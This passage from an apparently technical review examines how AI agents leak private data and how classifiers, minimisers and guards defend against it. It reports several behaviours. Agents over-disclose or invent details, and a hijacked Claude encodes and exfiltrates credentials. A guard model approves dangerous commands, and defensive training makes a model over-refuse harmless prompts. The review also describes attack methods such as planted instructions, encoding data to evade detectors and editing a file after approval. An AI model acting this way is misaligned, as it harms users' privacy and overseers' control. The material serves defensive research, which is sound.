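| Element | Sensitivity | Necessity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confirm appointment" button | 0 | 10 | Keep |
| Phone number in the form | 6 | 10 | Placeholder |
| Bank login code in a notification | 10 | 0 | Remove |
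| Advertisement | 0 | 0 | Remove |

Some training errors matter more than others. If the model overestimates the need for a bank login code, only an accurate sensitivity score keeps the code from the server. The same mistake about an advertisement does little harm. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply each error in the necessity score by a weight, where s and n are the correct sensitivity and necessity scores and λ is a number they choose:

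weight = 1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10)

The weight is 1 + λ for the login code and 1 for the advertisement.

The researchers tested MINIM on 662 screen-task pairs, using pages from shopping sites, Reddit and Gmail with private items added. It kept 94.9% of the elements that the tasks needed. It exposed 10.1% as much unneeded private content, weighted by sensitivity, as sending the full screen would. Seven general language models prompted to give the same scores kept slightly more of the needed elements but exposed 19% to 31% by the same measure. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, exposed the most.

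MINIM only partly fits Xiang and colleagues' position. It separates a model's judgement from a fixed rule, and the model returns only numbers, but the model reads everything on the screen, including emails and web pages that an attacker may have written. Yu and colleagues assume a server that follows the rules while collecting whatever it receives, and they exclude prompt injection from their tests. Their results show how well a small set of scores can separate needed from unneeded data, but not how reliable the scores would be if an attacker tried to change them.

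### Chrome's critic

Google has built a stricter version of this idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a model called the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The planning model reads web pages, so a planted instruction can mislead it. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and decides whether the action serves the user's goal. If not, it vetoes the action and the planning model must try again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

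Parker writes that the critic "has less context, but it also has a simpler job". Berschadski (2026) confirms in *Future Mode Part 2* that the critic still saw only metadata in August 2026. Neither gives figures for how often the critic stops an attack or blocks something the user wanted, so outsiders can't yet judge how much it helps.

Other controls limit what a mistake by the critic can expose. A separate check, which also reads no web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task, and the agent can use only those. A program restricts links written by the model to known public addresses, because a new link could carry private data. The agent also asks the user before it visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including some that deal with medical information. A booking through a clinic's website might therefore require the user's approval even if the critic allows it.

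Limiting the sites does little to protect data from the clinic, since the clinic is relevant to the task. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that network controls in general can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved recipient, but not from telling an approved one too much. The paper proposes checking each flow against the sender, recipient, task and type of data, which is roughly what contextual integrity requires.

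That check depends on knowing what the message contains. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) argues that a model looking only at the contents of a tool call can't detect every improper disclosure. One of its test attacks gets the agent to use a social security number where the task calls for a phone number. A critic that saw only "fill in the phone number" would have no basis for blocking the call. A rule-based detector could help here because the number has a recognisable format, but not with a sentence about depression in a comments field.

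### Strangers' text in the user's own store

AirGapAgent's protection depends on both the task and the user's store being trustworthy. Bagdasarian and colleagues say the store could in principle include emails and documents, but they tested only profiles with named fields. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the results apply to fixed, invented profiles. A real mailbox receives text from strangers every day, so a store that includes one may not be trustworthy.

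If the minimiser searches the mailbox for an insurance number, it may read an attacker's email. The attacker could use that email to try to make the minimiser treat a psychiatric history as required for medical bookings. The attacker wouldn't have to be the clinic, but would benefit most from also controlling the clinic's address. Hiding the clinic's current message from the minimiser wouldn't help if an earlier message from the same sender were already in the mailbox.

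An engineer could reduce this risk by giving the minimiser only the field names. AirGapAgent's prompts come close to this. The first gives the model the profile's format and has it decide, field by field, whether the user should reveal the information. The second has the model apply those decisions to the actual data. If a program did the second job instead, the model would never read what the fields contain. This works for a profile but not for a mailbox, where the label "email from my sister" doesn't show whether the message mentions her illness.

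A developer could also trust only part of the mailbox. *Contextual Agent Security* leaves this choice to developers and notes that trusting more context allows a more accurate policy but gives attackers more ways to influence it. For instance, a developer might trust email addresses from a company's monitored domain but nothing else in the messages. The model could then limit an agent to one team's address instead of allowing every address at the company. For the booking assistant, the developer might trust the user's own sent mail and messages from her insurer. Her sent mail may quote other people's messages, though, so a program would have to remove the quotations first.

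### Values the attacker can choose

Turning a message into fields removes the sender's wording, but the sender still decides what goes into the fields. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing an earlier defence that removes potentially malicious text before a judge decides whether to change the plan. They think an attacker who adapts to that defence may still mislead the judge.

In their example, a user asks an agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. Planted text makes the agent find a higher price. A rule that checks only who receives the money would allow the payment, and a judge that was given only "pay Joe, $1,000" might have no evidence that the flowers cost $100.

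Abdelnabi and colleagues' other firewall deals with part of this problem. A language model converts each incoming message into fields from a fixed list. A program then deletes any field that isn't on the list and any value that has the wrong type or isn't a permitted option. Names are harder to restrict because a hotel could be called almost anything, so the program gives the assistant a label such as "hotel_1" and restores the real name when the assistant replies. If planted text causes the model to convert a message incorrectly, the program still rejects anything that doesn't fit the format.

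The program might reduce the clinic's message to an appointment time and a list of six requested details. It drops the clinic's argument about antidepressants and rash treatments because the format has no field for it. But "psychiatric history" is a valid item on the list, so the program will correctly pass on that request. The other firewall keeps the history private by controlling what data the assistant receives. Together, the two firewalls protect against the clinic's persuasion, but they also discard a medical reason that may have been true. Adding a field for "reason: treatment safety" would preserve the reason, but a dishonest clinic could also select it, so the system would have to treat it as a claim for the user or her doctor to confirm.

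### When the minimiser withholds too much

A minimiser that never sees the clinic's question has to predict what the clinic will need, and it will sometimes be wrong. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the general problem as unsolved: an agent should get as little access as possible, but nobody knows at the start exactly what data it will need, and asking the user each time is a burden.

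Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, show what can happen when the agent fills the gap itself. They gave browser agents a summary with all but one of the items required for a task, such as returning a purchase or completing a medical intake form. The agents could find the missing item in other files or account pages that the user hadn't offered. The form suggested that extra information would be helpful, but it contained no planted commands.

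Many of the agents searched the other sources and then shared more than the missing item. Across three agent programs and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agents that completed the task disclosed an average of 39% of the available details about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. They scored 36% on a measure of how much unneeded data about the user they disclosed and how sensitive it was. In the job application, three of the six models tested with one agent program invented an email address instead of looking for the real one.

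AirGapAgent would block this route because its conversational model has no access to the rest of the store. The experiment shows why instructions can't replace this separation. When Cheong and colleagues told agents which sources were off limits, disclosure fell in most tasks, but the agents completed only about 30% of their tasks.

A check just before submission worked better. A separate model, GPT-5.5, compared the completed form with the user's summary, and the system cleared any optional field containing something the summary didn't support. Averaged over three models, the score for unneeded data about the user fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and disclosure of details about other people fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task completion stayed at 65%.

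A dishonest site could exploit this check, because it always lets required fields through so that the form still works, and the site decides which fields are required. If a clinic marked psychiatric history as required, and the agent had already found the history and filled it in, the check would let it through. The tests didn't cover this, because the misleading forms had the same required fields as the honest ones. GPT-5.4 also filled a required field with an employer's name and a job title that weren't in the summary, and the check left them there.

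The remaining safeguard is the user. Bagdasarian and colleagues didn't test how well people would handle AirGapAgent's requests, and a pretext that fools a model might fool a person too. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task and learning from the user's earlier answers, so that the agent interrupts less often. For example, if a user had once refused to give a clinic her employer's name, the agent wouldn't need to ask her again.

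The timing of the request also matters. Cheong and colleagues argue that approval just before submission comes too late, because the agent has already read the sensitive sources and the user sees a form that looks complete. They recommend that people control what the agent may open while it works. AirGapAgent's requests come earlier, before the conversational model has the psychiatric history, so the user can refuse without having to notice it in a finished form.

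## How much private data each kind of classifier misses in ordinary text

A program can look up private data stored in named profile fields, but in emails and notes a classifier has to find the data first. Every kind of classifier misses some of it, even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

### Clean text and messy text

*Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared three tools that companies can run themselves: spaCy, the neural tagger that Presidio uses for names and places; Presidio itself, which adds patterns and checksums; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that was given a written list of the data types to find.

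The clean part of the test has 100 well-punctuated examples containing 350 private items, and the messy part has 560 examples containing 2,330 items. The messy part has 80 examples of each of seven problems: run-on text, chatty language, ambiguous words (such as a manager called Alexa), abbreviations, many types of data crowded together, typos and mixed languages.

On the clean text, spaCy's recall was 85.3%, Presidio's 89.3% and Qwen's 91.7%. All three did worse on the messy text:

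| Recall on messy text | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supported types | 70.6% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Names | 95.1% | 95.1% | 77.7% |
| Locations | 45.7% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | – | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | – | 76.3% | 100% |
| Social security numbers | – | 100% | 92.2% |
| IP addresses | – | 100% | 86.3% |
| Card numbers | – | 70.0% | 54.3% |
| Dates of birth | – | 100% | 98.9% |
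| Street addresses | – | – | 98.1% |

Presidio did best on data with a rigid format. It found every social security number, even when the surrounding sentence was messy. It missed phone numbers with extensions and email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out. Qwen handled typos much better than the other two, probably because its training data included plenty of misspelled text.

All three tools missed more than half of the locations. Many of the test's city names were invented, such as "Kellieborough", and the tools almost never recognised them. They would probably miss fewer real place names.

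Qwen marked more of the private data than its recall suggests. It often treated a city as part of a longer street address, and it labelled many card numbers as social security numbers. Both count as misses, but an assistant that masked everything the model marked would leak neither. The wrong label matters more when a table lists the types of data each recipient may have, because a shop that should receive a card number wouldn't get one labelled as a social security number.

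Some of Qwen's other failures would cause leaks. It missed 22% of names in the messy text and 27% in the clean text. In 14 of the 560 messy examples, it returned output that the program couldn't read. An engineer can have the program hold a message when the output is unreadable, but a missed name produces no such error.

Presidio produced more false positives than Qwen. On messy text, 74.4% of the items Presidio marked were correct (its precision), compared with 92.0% for Qwen. About half of the dates of birth Presidio reported were wrong, because it marked stray numbers such as "6574" as dates.

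These figures are better for comparing kinds of failure than for predicting leaks from a real mailbox. A program generated the messy examples from 56 sentence templates, so a tool that fails on one template may fail on ten examples. The scoring was lenient, because a tool got full credit for marking any part of an item, even if the rest stayed readable. Zafar and Nowaczyk also scored each tool only on the types of data it fully supports, so spaCy's 70.6% covers names and locations but not the phone and card numbers it can't detect. Qwen2.5-3B is a small model from 2024 that wasn't trained for this task, so its results don't represent current language models.

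### The chance of a miss in one message

Suppose a message contains four sensitive items, and the classifier finds each one with a probability of 0.78, which is about the overall recall of Presidio and Qwen on messy text. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one item is:

1 − 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.63

About 63% of such messages would therefore still contain a sensitive item after filtering. To get that share below 5%, the classifier would need about 98.7% recall on each item.

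Misses probably aren't independent, because typos throughout a message make every item in it harder to find. That would concentrate the misses in fewer messages. In the extreme case, where the classifier finds either everything or nothing in a message, only 22% of messages would leak, but each would leak all four items.

The chance of missing something also depends heavily on which types of data the message contains. Based on its recall for each type, Presidio has about a 9% chance of missing at least one item in a messy message with a name, an email address, a date of birth and a social security number. The chance is about 77% if the message instead has a name, a phone number, a card number and a city.

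### Larger models on tutoring transcripts

Larger language models don't necessarily miss less private data. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on MathEd-PII, a set of 1,000 real maths tutoring sessions in which invented details replace the original personal data. With a basic prompt, the models' recall ranged from 57.8% for GPT-4 Turbo to 77.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two versions of Presidio reached 74.7% and 78.1%.

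The models were much better at leaving harmless text alone. Presidio's precision was 23% to 25% because it often mistook sums for personal data. One version marked 3,386 harmless pieces of text as dates in sessions that contained only a handful of private ones.

The researchers then tested three of the models with two prompts that explained the subject. One included a warning that maths can look like personal data. The other also stated whether each message came from a passage with a lot of maths.

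| Model | Recall, basic prompt | Recall, with warning | Recall, with passages marked | Precision, basic prompt | Precision, with passages marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.0% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 88.7% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.7% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 75.9% | 80.0% |

Explaining the subject changed recall only within the margin of error. It mostly helped with false positives, and only for two of the three models. With the basic prompt, Gemini 3 Pro found 82% of private items in ordinary conversation but 59% in passages with a lot of maths. Marking those passages raised the 59% only to 62%.

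The comparison may favour Presidio. The tutoring platform had already removed personal data with its own Presidio-based system, and the original text was no longer available. The researchers had a language model check the redactions and look for missed data, and they reviewed a sample of its work. The model found 201 messages with missed data, most of them containing names. Presidio typically recognised "Olivia" in a greeting but not "olivia". The answer key omits anything that both Presidio and the language model missed, so all these recall figures may be too high.

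### Taggers built to find personal data

Small models trained to find personal data can do very well on text similar to their training data. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free OpenAI tagger that can run on a laptop and marks eight kinds of data, such as names, phone numbers and passwords. It found 98% of the private-data tokens in a standard set of synthetic texts.

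The tagger's recall was much lower on short sentences that OpenAI generated to test how much it relies on clues. In some, the identifying words come before the data, as in "This is my home landline number", followed by the number. In others they come after it, and the rest contain only the number.

| Recall of OpenAI's tagger | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |
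| Account numbers | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

This could affect the booking assistant when the clinic asks for a phone number and the assistant replies with the number alone, because the clue is in the clinic's message. An engineer could give the tagger both messages, or check the draft before the assistant shortens it.

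Older tools also depend on clues, such as the text naming the type of data. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, ran three tools on about 17,000 generated texts with data in the formats of several countries. In the simplest texts, Presidio found nothing in 3% of cases when the text named the type of data and in 12% when it didn't. For Piiranha, a popular tagger, the figures were 22% and 39%. These failures are severe because each text contained more than one private item. When Presidio did find the item under test, it gave the wrong type more than 80% of the time. Some types look much alike, such as Indian payment IDs and email addresses.

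Training OpenAI's tagger on a tenth of the training examples from a set of medical and legal questions raised the share of private tokens it found in that set from 79.5% to 96.0%. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a separate evaluation on 32 datasets, found that the tagger outperformed Presidio on every personal-data set but failed on non-Latin scripts. OpenAI reported better results for those scripts on generated text, with recall of 88.9% for Hindi and 92.1% for Mandarin. De Bourcy and colleagues describe the tagger as an aid to data minimisation and warn users not to treat it as a guarantee of anonymity.

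### Illness, religion and other sensitive facts

None of that tagger's eight categories covers health, but the booking assistant most needs to recognise the user's psychiatric history. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five classifiers on 1,000 generated records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of data. The most sensitive group includes religion, ethnicity, crime, medical information, allergies and dates of birth.

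| Classifier | Kind | Recall on the most sensitive group |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a tagger | 7% |
| GLiNER | Tagger that accepts new category names | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Tagger with eight categories | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 77% |

The language models' lead was even larger on partial details, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number. Claude found 84% of these, GPT-4.1 78% and Presidio 2%.

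The ranking probably applies to other text better than the exact figures do. Vats and colleagues note that generated text may express an illness or a religion more clearly than people do. Much of the OpenAI tagger's 57% came from its broad label for account and identity numbers, and it did poorly on categories such as religion. Even Claude missed nearly a quarter of the group.

*PIIBench* (2026), which combines ten public datasets, also shows that recall can be very low when a test covers many types of private data. Presidio had the highest overall score in the comparison but found only 12.7% of the items. Piiranha, trained on one dataset, found 3.8%. Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, possibly because invented numbers often fail the checksum it requires.

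### What counts as a miss

Measured recall also depends on what researchers label as private. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, tested their own small tagger and three larger ones. They set each tagger's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given type of data in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on two public datasets, once with the original labels and once with new labels based on their own written definitions.

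The tagger found 92.3% of the social security numbers in one dataset when scored against the new labels, and 23.7% when scored against the original labels. The texts and the tagger's output were the same both times.

Most of the difference came from numbers without context. For example, the original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but Hsu and Berlin's definition excludes it because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. This keeps a tagger from flagging every order number, but a user whose passport number went to a stranger in that sentence would probably call it a leak. GPT-5 Mini applied the new labels, and in a sample of the labels it removed from this dataset, two other language models agreed with about 70% of the removals.

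People disagree too, especially about data that is private only in some settings. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand, most of them based on real ones, marking some items as unsafe to share in any context and others as dependent on context. When 85 people redacted parts of these documents, they removed 89.4% of the items marked unsafe in any context and 47.7% of the context-dependent ones. Some people removed nearly all the context-dependent items and others hardly any.

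Brynjólfsson and colleagues designed a score that mainly rewards removing the items that are always unsafe and penalises removing harmless text. Out of a maximum of 1, the best large language models averaged 0.71 and OpenAI's tagger scored 0.58. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, these models matched the researchers' labels slightly better than the participants' majority choices did, averaging 0.81 against 0.77. But the test doesn't include a user's request or the conversation around it, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell which details a clinic needs.

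### Whether a detail may be shared

To test that, researchers first have to decide what an agent should have shared. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, did this by trial and error, using prompts that people had sent to chatbots and medical and legal exam questions. A program could keep each private detail, make it vaguer or remove it. It began with the most private version of the prompt and restored details step by step until the chatbot's answer was good enough. Answers to exam questions had to be correct, and GPT-4o judged whether answers to the other prompts were as useful as the answers to the full prompts.

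When GPT-5 was the chatbot, most of the details were unnecessary. In the everyday prompts, the program removed 85.7% of them, made 8.6% vaguer and kept 5.7%. The researchers then asked nine models to predict, without trial and error, whether each detail should be removed, made vaguer or kept. Most of their predictions revealed more than necessary, and on the medical questions nearly all did. The models often made a detail vaguer when they could have removed it, even though their instructions explained that removal gave more protection.

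The 85.7% figure doesn't apply to a clinic booking. A chatbot can draft a letter with a placeholder that a program later replaces with the name, but a clinic needs the actual name. The models' tendency to keep too much is more relevant, because a minimiser has to make the same kind of prediction.

Training can improve this kind of judgement. *CAPID* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a personal detail was relevant to a user's question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was right 51% of the time before training on this task and 93% afterwards. This result is promising for a narrow job such as booking appointments, but someone would have to supply training examples that reflect the user's own view of what is relevant.

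Other tests fix the correct answers when the scenarios are written. *CI-Work* (2026) tests workplace agents on scenarios that normally contain four entries the agent needs to pass on and four it should withhold. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. GPT-5.2 both generated the scenarios and evaluated the results, so any quirks in how it handles workplace privacy would affect both.

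*Capable but Careless* (2026), a test of 15 agents that operate computers, also starts from lists of what to share and what to withhold. It checks the agent's message with both a text-matching program and a language model. If only the model reports a leak, the test counts it only when the message strongly supports it, to limit false alarms. Gupta and colleagues used two language models as judges and chose how to combine their verdicts by comparing the results with human labels. In summaries of what an agent had gathered, a private detail counted as a leak only if both judges found it, because such details were often mixed with useful information. In messages between agents, one judge was enough.

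Newer models still make these mistakes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in Gupta and colleagues' test and Claude Opus 5 in Guo and colleagues' tests. But those agents were carrying out tasks, and a model that leaks a detail while writing an email might still recognise the leak if asked about it directly. Models acting as judges have recognised leaks more reliably when given a list of what to protect.

### Which question each kind of classifier answers well

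| Kind of classifier | What is this data? | May this recipient have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | Very good for fixed formats, poor for most other data | Can't judge; needs a table written in advance |
| Entity recogniser | Good for the types it has learned, in text like its training data | Can't judge; needs the same table |
| Language model | Best of the three for illness, religion and partial details, but still misses many | Can judge, fairly well with a clear policy and unreliably without one |

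For the booking assistant, pattern matching is the best way to find an insurance number with a fixed format. A language model is more likely to detect a sentence about the user's depression, and only the language model can assess whether this clinic needs that information. Its assessment would be more reliable if the user had already written that her psychiatric history should go only to clinics giving her psychiatric treatment.

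## What happens when text is written to defeat the classifier

Tests on ordinary text measure how often a classifier misses private data by accident. An attacker tries to cause misses, and how they do it depends on the kind of classifier and on which text they can write or influence.

### Evading a recogniser, instructing a model

A recogniser misses data written in a form its rules or model don't cover. Presidio, for example, misses some email addresses with "at" and "dot" spelled out, which people write without meaning to deceive anyone. An attacker can search for such gaps, and each one found works every time until someone changes the rules or the model. However, instructions and false reasons in the text have no effect on a recogniser.

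A language-model classifier can also miss disguised data, although it recognises many more forms than a deterministic one. Even when it recognises the data, other text in its input, whether a planted instruction or just a false reason, can change the label it returns. In the AirGapAgent tests, context hijacking used invented reasons to make ordinary agents reveal most of their private fields.

These failures require the attacker to control different text:

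| Classifier | How an attacker can make it fail | What the attacker must influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector or entity recogniser | Get the data written in a form it doesn't know | How the draft presents the user's data |
| Language model that reads the clinic's message | The same, or give it an instruction or a false reason | Any text in its input |
| Language model that sees only a structured record | Get a false value into the record | A value that the record takes from outside |

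The clinic writes its own message, so it can directly address a language model that reads it. But the assistant writes the reply, so to get the user's data past a recogniser, the clinic has to influence the assistant's wording. An ordinary request can do this to some extent. OpenAI's tagger misses many more phone numbers when nothing in the text identifies them as phone numbers, so a clinic could lower the tagger's recall just by asking for short answers.

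### A hijacked agent can disguise the data

An attacker who has taken control of the agent can get past a recogniser much more easily. Although the recogniser doesn't follow instructions, the agent that writes the text it checks does, so the attacker can have the agent reword, translate or encode the private data it holds before the recogniser sees it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste into Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One of its steps was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

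The exercise didn't include a recogniser, but one that looked for credentials in their usual format would probably have missed the encoded version. A language-model classifier would also have had little to detect, since the instruction came from the user and, according to Anthropic, nothing was anomalous. Anthropic concludes that only controls on the agent's environment would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

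Rules about destinations can fail as well. In another case Anthropic describes, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. A program checked only which server the upload was going to, not which account, and allowed it because the agent can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that use any key other than the session's own. An engineer who lets the booking assistant use a popular web-form service could make the same mistake, since the clinic and an attacker may both have accounts there.

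An agent may also get approval for one thing and then do another. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found this flaw in an early version of a system for checking an agent's actions. The system approved a description of an action but didn't check that the file it later ran was unchanged. Two of seven attacks that changed the file after approval deleted a decoy. Once the system checked the file's fingerprint before running it, none of the seven ran. The booking assistant has the same weakness if it can edit a draft after the classifier has approved it, so a program should send exactly the text that the classifier read.

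### Guarding an agent's commands

Jing also compared language models with written rules as checks on the commands an agent gives a computer. Jing told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 commands five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous commands and 94.7% of those Jing had rewritten to get past a check.

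Those rates make the models look worse than they were. A model could tell the system to run a command, ask for approval or refuse. Jing counted asking as permission, on the assumption that no person is present and the agent approves its own request. A model that followed its instruction perfectly by asking about every dangerous command would therefore have been scored as permitting 100% of them, even though it would have let none through on its own if a user had been available to answer.

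GPT-6 Astra did badly, though. It never refused, and it told the system to run 67.3% of all commands without asking. It must have approved at least about 45% of the dangerous and rewritten commands outright, even if it approved every command of the other kinds. Jing reports that one model, evidently this one, treated a bare request to go ahead as sufficient authorisation.

The models were also inconsistent. At temperature zero, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. I would expect far less variation from a classifier that returns a single label. The models may have varied more because they could write up to 2,000 tokens before deciding. An attacker may be able to get past such a guard by repeating a refused request.

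For comparison, Jing built a program that checks each command against 17 written rules, and added further protections in stages. The test used 117 rewritten commands:

| Protection | Rewritten commands that got through | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full set of checks | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full set of checks and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

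More than two in five rewritten commands got past the text-matching rules, even though such rules can't be persuaded. The sandbox then stopped three quarters of the commands that had passed the full set of checks. It limits which files a program can change, so whether it blocks a command depends much more on what the command does than on how it is written. The sandbox also accounted for every refusal of a normal task, mostly because it and the rules allowed different folders.

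The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. A direct comparison of 88 commands is more convincing. The real sandbox stopped 45 that succeeded when Jing turned it off, and none succeeded only with it on.

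These tests cover commands, not private data, and a sandbox cannot detect that a sentence is about depression. For the booking assistant, the nearest equivalent to a sandbox is a restriction that applies whatever the text contains, such as a form with four typed fields that can be sent only to the clinic.

### A classifier that reads the attacker's page

Phishing detection is closer to the release decision, because a language model has to label material that an attacker wrote. For *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built 2,000 fake login pages imitating ten well-known brands. Each page contained a planted message, usually where a human visitor wouldn't notice it. Four models received each page's code, screenshot and address, and had to classify the page as phishing or legitimate. Without the planted messages, all four labelled every page correctly.

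| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The detailed prompt contained instructions for inspecting a page, which greatly helped GPT-5 but made Grok worse. The full defence marked the page as untrusted, gave the model the brand's real web addresses and rejected answers in the wrong format.

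The most effective messages gave an innocent explanation for the page. With the minimal prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. A clinic that invents a medical reason for wanting a psychiatric history would be using the same approach. The phishing detector could at least compare the page's address with the brand's real one. The booking assistant can check a clinic's address similarly, but it has no list to check the clinic's reason against.

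Koide and colleagues counted refusals and unreadable answers as successful attacks, because such answers stop an automatic phishing filter from working. A release classifier can treat them as "block", so those attacks would delay the booking without leaking anything. The table therefore overstates the risk of a leak by an unknown amount.

Llama 4 still failed in 25% of 40 cases, and GPT-5 in 20%, when asked the simpler question of whether a page requires login details. With the defence, weaker models also wrongly flagged more legitimate websites. Gemma flagged 25.2% of 250, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5. All four models date from 2025.

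### Defences that learn what attacks look like

Developers can also train a model to ignore or reject injected instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues found in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) that such training can teach a model to react to how attacks usually look rather than what they are meant to do. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in each prompt. An ordinary Llama 3 model refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second. After one kind of defensive training, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second, presumably because the attacks in its training data came late in the prompt.

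Adding a single word that often appears in attacks had a similar effect. It raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while comparable technical words did not. A booking assistant with this kind of defence might reject a clinic's genuine reply because of one word in it.

Li and colleagues measured how often harmless text was wrongly refused, not how often attacks were missed. But a defence that relies on familiar wording could also miss unfamiliar attacks, and an experiment on retraining agents suggests that this happens. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers used two automated tools to attack one small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and tested it with three new attacks.

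The model was easier to hijack after training on the larger collection. The worst of the new attacks succeeded in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, compared with 27.5% after training on the smaller collection. The researchers think this happened because the tools kept producing the same few tricks in new wording. The test is small, and they chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, but three of their four setups showed the same pattern.

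They then built PIPETTE, which rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent on the results. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

Such attackers use an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence or revise in response to it until the attack works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

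### What repeated attempts add

A low success rate on one attempt can become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5% to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 0.1% success rate would give 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, after 100 attempts. Rounding could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give about 5.4%.

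Other results show a clearer gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for an older Claude model after one, 10 and 100 attempts, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives rates for that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after one and 15. The tests differ, so each row compares a model only with the formula:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
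|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula's estimates are too high in every row because the attempts aren't independent. Some situations are much easier to attack than others, and further attempts in a hard one may achieve nothing. In one test in the system card, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer, and 0.54% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all the successes came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked.

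Attackers also tend to repeat themselves, and fifty rewordings of a trick that a model has learned to resist are less likely to succeed than fifty different tricks. However, an attacker who studies each refusal may have a better chance next time. In these tests, the first two effects seem to have outweighed this third one.

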